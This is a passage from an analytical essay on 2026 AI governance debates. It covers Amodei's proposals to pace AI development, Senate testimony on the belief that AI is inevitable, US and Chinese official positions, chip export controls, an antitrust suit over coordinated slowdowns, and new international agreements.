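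Some of Amodei's other positions also fit poorly with the theory that he is just protecting a lead. He wants federal law to let states impose stricter rules, and he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they obeyed the law. Both policies would expose Anthropic and its competitors to more lawsuits and regulation. Mowshowitz, who harshly criticizes much else in the essay, strongly agrees with him on both.

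Karpf's more practical objection concerns the evaluators' pay and authority. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs paying around $400,000 a year. If evaluators who sit beside its employees earn a fifth of that, they will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn as much, the money will probably come from people who have invested in Anthropic. Bank supervisors have real power because the government requires banks to admit them. Karpf expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001.

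In September Amodei asked governments to require evaluators at other frontier companies, and in November he proposed that the requirement include licensed testers and the power to block training. This proposal largely answers Karpf's point about enforcement, and it makes his claim that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself hard to defend. It doesn't solve the problem of pay, since even government inspectors would be tempted by jobs at the companies they inspect.

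Karpf believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but expects commercial incentives to distort his judgement in predictable ways. This criticism is more useful than an accusation of bad faith because it would apply to anyone who ran the company.

Published essays can't settle whether Amodei is right. They show what a company said and promised on a certain date, and whether that fits its earlier statements. But Amodei knows that customers, recruits and regulators read them, and by his own account a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic hire, so the text is weak evidence of his sincerity. Outside pressure may also have influenced the timing. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) had attacked the company for pursuing AI that builds itself, and *Anthropic hits pause on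 the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described the delay as coming amid mounting criticism from people Anthropic once counted as allies.

Private records can reveal more than public statements, as Altman's 2015 email does. In its public announcement that December, OpenAI described a research institution that would put a good outcome for all above its own interests. The email is compatible with that, but it also shows how much the founders were thinking about beating Google. Decisions that could put a lab at a disadvantage are also informative. In January, Anthropic must decide whether its security and alignment are good enough to start training. If it waits even though a competitor has overtaken it, that will be better evidence of its priorities than another essay.

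## How the belief shapes resistance to slowing down

Two of the three steps in Amodei's September plan depend on governments, and many politicians doubt that governments can or should slow AI down. In 2023 they often argued that it was already too late to contain AI. By 2026 they usually argued that China would keep developing it even if the United States slowed down.

### Six hearings in the Senate

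Rachel Leach's study *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* covers about 15 hours of recorded testimony from six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach grouped passages from the testimony by theme. Three beliefs came up often: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is unavoidable, and that American companies must lead it to protect the country's values and interests.

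Senator Cory Booker also used the genie image at the hearings, as did Dally, the Nvidia executive. Booker said "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle". Leach describes ideas like this as spreading from the industry to senators. But Booker spoke at the first hearing, in May 2023, and Dally at the third, that September, so Booker can't have picked up the image from Dally's testimony. He may have heard it from someone else in the industry, or may just have used a cliché that people had applied to nuclear weapons for decades.

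The paper lists 21 witnesses in its methods and appendix, but its findings count industry representatives as ten of sixteen. This discrepancy affects its claim that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. The appendix classes only eight of the 21 purely as current members of the industry. Including five more who used to work in it or have a mixed label raises the share to 62%, but those five include well-known critics of AI companies, such as Gary Marcus and Margaret Mitchell.

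Leach also points out that industry witnesses called AI inevitable while warning that heavy regulation would stifle it. Taken literally, these claims contradict each other, but they are compatible if the witnesses meant that AI was inevitable worldwide and that the U.S. could lose its lead. Dally's remark about "preserving the U.S. lead" fits this reading.

### The pause letter and Senator Blumenthal

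In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said the pause should be public, verifiable and joined by all the key developers, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the developers didn't agree quickly. It disputed inevitability by citing human cloning as one of the technologies that society had already paused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no major lab paused.

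Bengio and Russell both testified at the second Senate hearing, in July 2023. Senator Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, told them that some experts wanted a pause and added, "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared AI to a gold rush, with everybody trying to reach the gold and hardly any law enforcers.

Blumenthal's prediction was right, but he explained it by a lack of rules, and few people were better placed than he was to propose some. In Beardsley's terms, the pause's supporters still had a move that might have worked, and Blumenthal was predicting that Congress, perhaps including himself, would not make it.

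Leach concludes that Blumenthal's belief in inevitability led him to think that legislation to slow AI, or even to shape it meaningfully, would not happen. The claim about shaping AI is doubtful, because in September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published a framework that would require companies to get a licence from an independent body to develop the most advanced models. Congress never passed it, but Blumenthal probably wouldn't have written it if he had thought that law couldn't shape AI. He seems to have thought licensing was possible even though he saw no hope of a pause.

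Leach's study of themes can't show that the belief changed anyone's vote, because it gives representative quotations without counting how often each idea came up or comparing senators who used the language of inevitability with those who didn't. Congress might have done nothing even without the belief. Superville and Tang (2026) note in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* that even narrow attempts to regulate the technology industry have failed over the years, including when nobody was calling AI unstoppable. A better test would compare members of Congress from the same party with similar districts and donors, to see whether those who had called AI inevitable were less likely to sponsor bills restricting it.

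### Do people who think AI is unstoppable want less regulation?

Pollsters have rarely asked the same people both whether anyone can stop AI and whether they want governments to regulate it, so most of the evidence is indirect. Some of the best evidence comes from psychological studies of how people react to things they expect to happen.

Just before the 2000 US presidential election, Aaron Kay, Maria Jimenez and John Jost surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and people with no party. They told different respondents different things about how likely George W. Bush and Al Gore were to win. *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo* (2002) reports that supporters of both parties found a candidate more desirable when they thought he was more likely to win, even if they opposed him. People with no party, who presumably cared less, did not. If people respond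 to AI the same way, those with the most at stake may be the quickest to accept it once they think it is coming.

A later experiment suggests that a small doubt about whether a change will happen can greatly affect how people respond to it. Kristin Laurin, Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons (2012), in *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, told participants that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would make people safer. Participants who read that the government would definitely lower the limits favoured the idea more than a comparison group did. Those who read that it would very probably lower them favoured the idea *less* than the comparison group, as if they still hoped to prevent it. People may therefore be more likely to accept AI replacing most jobs if an executive says that it certainly will, and to oppose it if the executive says that it almost certainly will.

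These experiments measured opinions right after people had read a short text, and a speed limit is a small matter compared with losing one's job. *Unstoppable climate change?* (2019), by Adam Mayer and E. Keith Smith, used surveys from many countries to study a bigger issue. People who thought climate change was unstoppable were less willing to pay to limit it and less likely to have changed their own behaviour. But the cause could run the other way, since people who don't want to pay have a motive to decide that paying is pointless.

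If talk of inevitability weakens support for regulation, it hasn't done so by much. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed about 2,400 American adults and estimated that 51% of the public supported a pause on some AI research, with 25% opposed. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by the Future of Life Institute, 64% thought that nobody should build superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns for limits, so its choice of questions may have skewed the results, but the gap is too wide for wording alone to explain.

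When Blumenthal said that a pause wasn't going to happen, about twice as many Americans supported one as opposed it. The belief may discourage legislators more than it discourages voters. It may also affect which policies people bother to ask for, and a survey that gives them a list of policies would miss that effect. Researchers could test this fairly cheaply by randomly assigning people to read either an essay like Mechanize's or a history of technologies that governments restrained, then asking both groups what they want their government to do about AI.

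### "They can slow down any time they want to"

The American officials who opposed Amodei in September 2026 mostly said that the companies could slow AI down themselves, rather than claiming that nobody could.

Superville and Tang reported that the investor David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the labs' leaders that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same point about a week later, saying that the labs "can slow down any time they want to" and that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face incident (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity, Scott Bessent says hyperscalers*). He also accused the labs of warning about extinction while asking the government for a "liability shield". But in his September essay, Amodei asked for a waiver from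 competition law for certain safety discussions, which would not protect a company from paying for the damage its AI caused.

*Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (Reuters, 2026) quotes Speaker Johnson as saying of AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should." But he then told the same reporters that the country couldn't have a moratorium because it would lose its edge to China. Two days earlier, he had said on CNN that "China will overlap" the United States if the government began to regulate AI, according to *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (Murphy, 2026).

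The two positions are hard to reconcile. If the leading American labs all slow down by the same amount, China gains the same ground whether they did it voluntarily or because a law required it. Johnson might reply that voluntary restraint is easier to reverse, or that he doesn't expect the companies to slow down much. But then his real objection is to compulsion, or to a large slowdown, and China matters less to his argument than he suggests. He was more open to other rules, saying that AI needed independent auditors and more transparency from developers, though he rejected a transnational agency to regulate it.

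President Trump used the China argument more consistently. On 13 September, at his golf resort in Ireland, he said the United States was ahead and he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins". He thought winning would itself help deal with the risks, and he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". A few days later, in a post that Pringle quotes, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 29 September he had lunch at the White House with Amodei, Musk and other company leaders. *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes him as saying that day "I will never stifle the growth of a technology" bigger than the industrial revolution, and also "We can't stifle it".

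The first of those remarks is a promise, and a president has no need to promise not to do something he can't do. The second could mean that AI progress is inevitable, but he immediately added that the country was "leading by a lot", so he more likely meant that stifling AI would be foolish.

Washington wasn't united behind him. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for decisive action "so that we can slow down". In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation and global cooperation were unlikely until a serious incident occurred.

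### The view from Beijing

Some Chinese commentators saw the American debate as an argument between two ways of holding China back. Qi noted in Global Times that Amodei had combined his call for pacing with demands for tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese labs that copy American models. The telecoms analyst Ma Jihua said leaders who are struggling to keep their lead "want everyone else to slow down". He predicted that no American company would slow down.

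Ma makes the American argument in reverse. Johnson expects China to keep going if the United States slows down, and Ma expects American companies to keep going while asking China to slow down. In the assurance game between two labs, each lab would hold back only if it was at least two-thirds confident that the other would too. On this evidence, neither the United States nor China has nearly that much confidence in the other.

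Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy, thought Americans always expected rivals to "do to them what they would do to others", a criticism that could also apply to his fellow commentators. But Global Times is a combative newspaper with a reason to collect hostile opinions, and Qiushi's November warning about human survival shows that some people in the Chinese system take the danger seriously. The Foreign Ministry's response was milder than Ma's. A spokesperson criticised "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and asked for open and inclusive development of AI, which leaves open the possibility of talks.

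Superville and Tang quote Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI, as saying that if Chinese developers reach the same conclusions about the risks, it "should be easy to cooperate" on slowing down. That is probably too optimistic, since each side may still doubt that the other will keep its word.

### Does China's pace depend on anyone's policy?

The claim that China will proceed regardless can mean that Chinese developers will *want* to continue if American ones slow down, which seems likely. It can also mean that they will advance just as fast whatever the United States does. The second claim is much stronger, and the argument against slowing down depends on something close to it.

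The United States has a smaller lead over China than its politicians sometimes imply. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi was the strongest model that people could download. This partly supports Johnson, because a long American pause could easily erase a three-month lead. The true lead may be larger, since the leading American labs have stronger models that they haven't released.

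American and Chinese AI models are only a few months apart, but the gap in computing power appears to be larger. Epoch AI (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated in November that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, had only about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares two sites, so it doesn't mean that China as a whole has 7% of America's computing power.

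This is partly because Chinese labs have used American resources. Many rented Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which export controls didn't cover. According to *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026), Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms also "distill" closed American models, which means training their own models on the answers the American ones give. The more Chinese progress depends on distillation, the more an American slowdown would slow China too.

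Suppose, with invented numbers, that American labs lead Chinese labs by three months, then work at half speed for six months and make three months' worth of progress. If Chinese labs keep their full speed, they make six months' worth and catch up. If they slow by a quarter because they have less American work to copy, they make four and a half months' worth and are still six weeks behind. The American lead shrinks in both cases, but the second leaves more time to negotiate, and tighter chip controls could leave even more.

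A test of those controls is already under way. Since 19 November, an American rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, including data centres abroad. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot, which makes Kimi, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to this computing power entirely. Forecasts from unnamed sources are weak evidence, and Moonshot might find ways round the rule. But if the forecast is even roughly right, the speed of one of China's best labs depends heavily on a US government decision.

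In December, however, the Chinese lab DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Answering users' questions is less demanding than training a frontier model, so this doesn't show that China can do without Nvidia. But each Huawei chip used to answer questions can free an Nvidia chip for training. Export controls also give Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on developing better chips. American policy may therefore slow China for some years but make it more independent afterwards.

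The American government evidently believes that policy can change the pace of AI, since its restrictions on China's chips are meant to do that. In June, Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI, according to *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026). An official who fears this and supports the restrictions can't also say that China's progress is beyond anyone's influence. It would be more accurate to say that China will keep trying and that the United States can affect how fast it succeeds.

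Using that influence to tighten chip controls makes it less risky for the United States to slow down, but it also makes China less likely to do so. Chinese commentators cite the controls when they call pacing a form of containment. The United States might ease the problem by offering to relax some controls in return for verified limits on both sides, though it would then give up part of the advantage that made the offer possible.

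### Obstacles that would outlast the belief

People can also resist slowing down for reasons unrelated to the belief that AI progress is inevitable, so several obstacles would remain even if every executive and politician gave up that belief.

The most obvious reason to resist slowing down is money. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US Treasury official, saw a "collective fatalism in the industry" about technology that somebody could invent, but his *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* gave at least as much weight to commercial pressure. In mid-September, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations of over a trillion dollars, though Altman had said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale. AI stocks fell in the week after the calls for a slowdown. Martin added that spending on AI equipment and buildings might amount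 to 2.5% of the American economy in 2027, so slowing down could hurt even people who own no AI shares.

Martin thinks the industry's fatalism explains why its leaders prefer pacing to a pause. If somebody is bound to invent the technology, an indefinite pause looks impractical, but it may still be possible to add enough "drag" to get safeguards ready. So the belief can lead people to support a slowdown as well as oppose one. It gives them less reason to reject a temporary pause, such as the six-month one proposed in the 2023 letter, than an indefinite one.

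Verification would also remain a problem. Governments that stopped believing AI progress is inevitable might fund better ways of inspecting data centres, but researchers would still have to invent them.

Competition law became an obstacle within a week. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, seeking to represent every paying subscriber in the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so subscribers get less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They say the agreement mostly took place on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. They also cite the employees' open letter from July.

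The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, which they call a "shortcut". They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies determined how safe it was.

The labs can't rely on good motives as a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept the dangers of competition as a defence. The labs have a better defence in arguing that saying pacing would be a good idea is different from agreeing to do it. But that defence gets weaker as their plans become more specific, and effective pacing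 would require them to settle specific terms, such as how long each lab must wait between models.

Amodei asked for the waiver because he had foreseen this. Altman thought OpenAI could start giving the public more confidence in its safety without one. Senator Hawley, who had wanted to license AI companies in 2023, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt them from competition law so they could collaborate, because they might use the exemption to stifle rivals. His fear is reasonable, but a regulator could limit the risk by supervising the talks and publishing any agreements.

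Together these positions make it very hard for a lab to slow down. Officials tell the companies to restrain themselves, but a company that does so alone may lose ground to its rivals. If the companies restrain themselves together, as Sacks suggested, their customers may sue. The government could solve this by requiring every lab to slow down or by protecting an agreement between them, but the president and leading members of Congress have refused. All of these are decisions that people could change, though the situation could easily feel inevitable to people inside a lab. A narrow waiver might be enough to change the labs' position, even if nobody first changed their mind about the future of AI.

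### What the new agreements commit anyone to

Several events in the autumn of 2026 suggest that governments and voters are willing to act on AI, but few of those events require anyone to slow it down.

| Event | Who acted | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord, 29 September | Trump and AI company leaders | Internal and external reviews, voluntarily |
| Data-centre ballots, 3 November | Voters in ten states | Local limits on construction, which vary from place to place |
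| Paris Call, 9 November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| US-China talks, November | Trump and Xi | No published terms for "joint guardrails" |
| UN proposal, 23 November | Secretary-General António Guterres | Nothing, unless countries take it up |

The ballot measures had the most direct effect. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures, of which the industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026) lists utility bills, water use and air pollution among opponents' reasons. None of these is a reason to slow AI as such, and a company that can't build in one town can look for another. A voter could consistently believe that AI is unstoppable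 and oppose a data centre nearby. But if enough places refuse data centres, AI companies could face higher costs and longer waits, much as builders of nuclear power plants did, even without any law about AI.

The Paris Call is closer to what Amodei asked for, since it deals with outside testing and was signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, along with countries including France and Canada. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that it sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. A company that signs can still decide that testing isn't "appropriate" for a particular model. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so the call does little to reassure a lab that worries about what those four will do. The alerts may be its most useful part, because OpenAI's competitors learned a good deal about their own risks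 from the Hugging Face incident.

Guterres went further, calling on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). As secretary-general, he can't make any country accept such a framework, and Johnson had already rejected a transnational regulator in September.

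The talks between the United States and China matter most for the argument that China will proceed regardless, and their results are the hardest to establish. After a summit in September, the American government announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents. In early October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported that the government would propose a system for emergencies. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control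 of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement.

Neither country has promised to develop AI more slowly. A channel for emergencies could still be worth having, because a government that hears about an accident quickly is less likely to mistake it for an attack. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, which limited no weapons. Less than two months later they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The hotline probably didn't cause the treaty, since the missile crisis had prompted both. The treaty was also easier to check than any limit on AI would be today, because each side could detect the other's tests from a distance.
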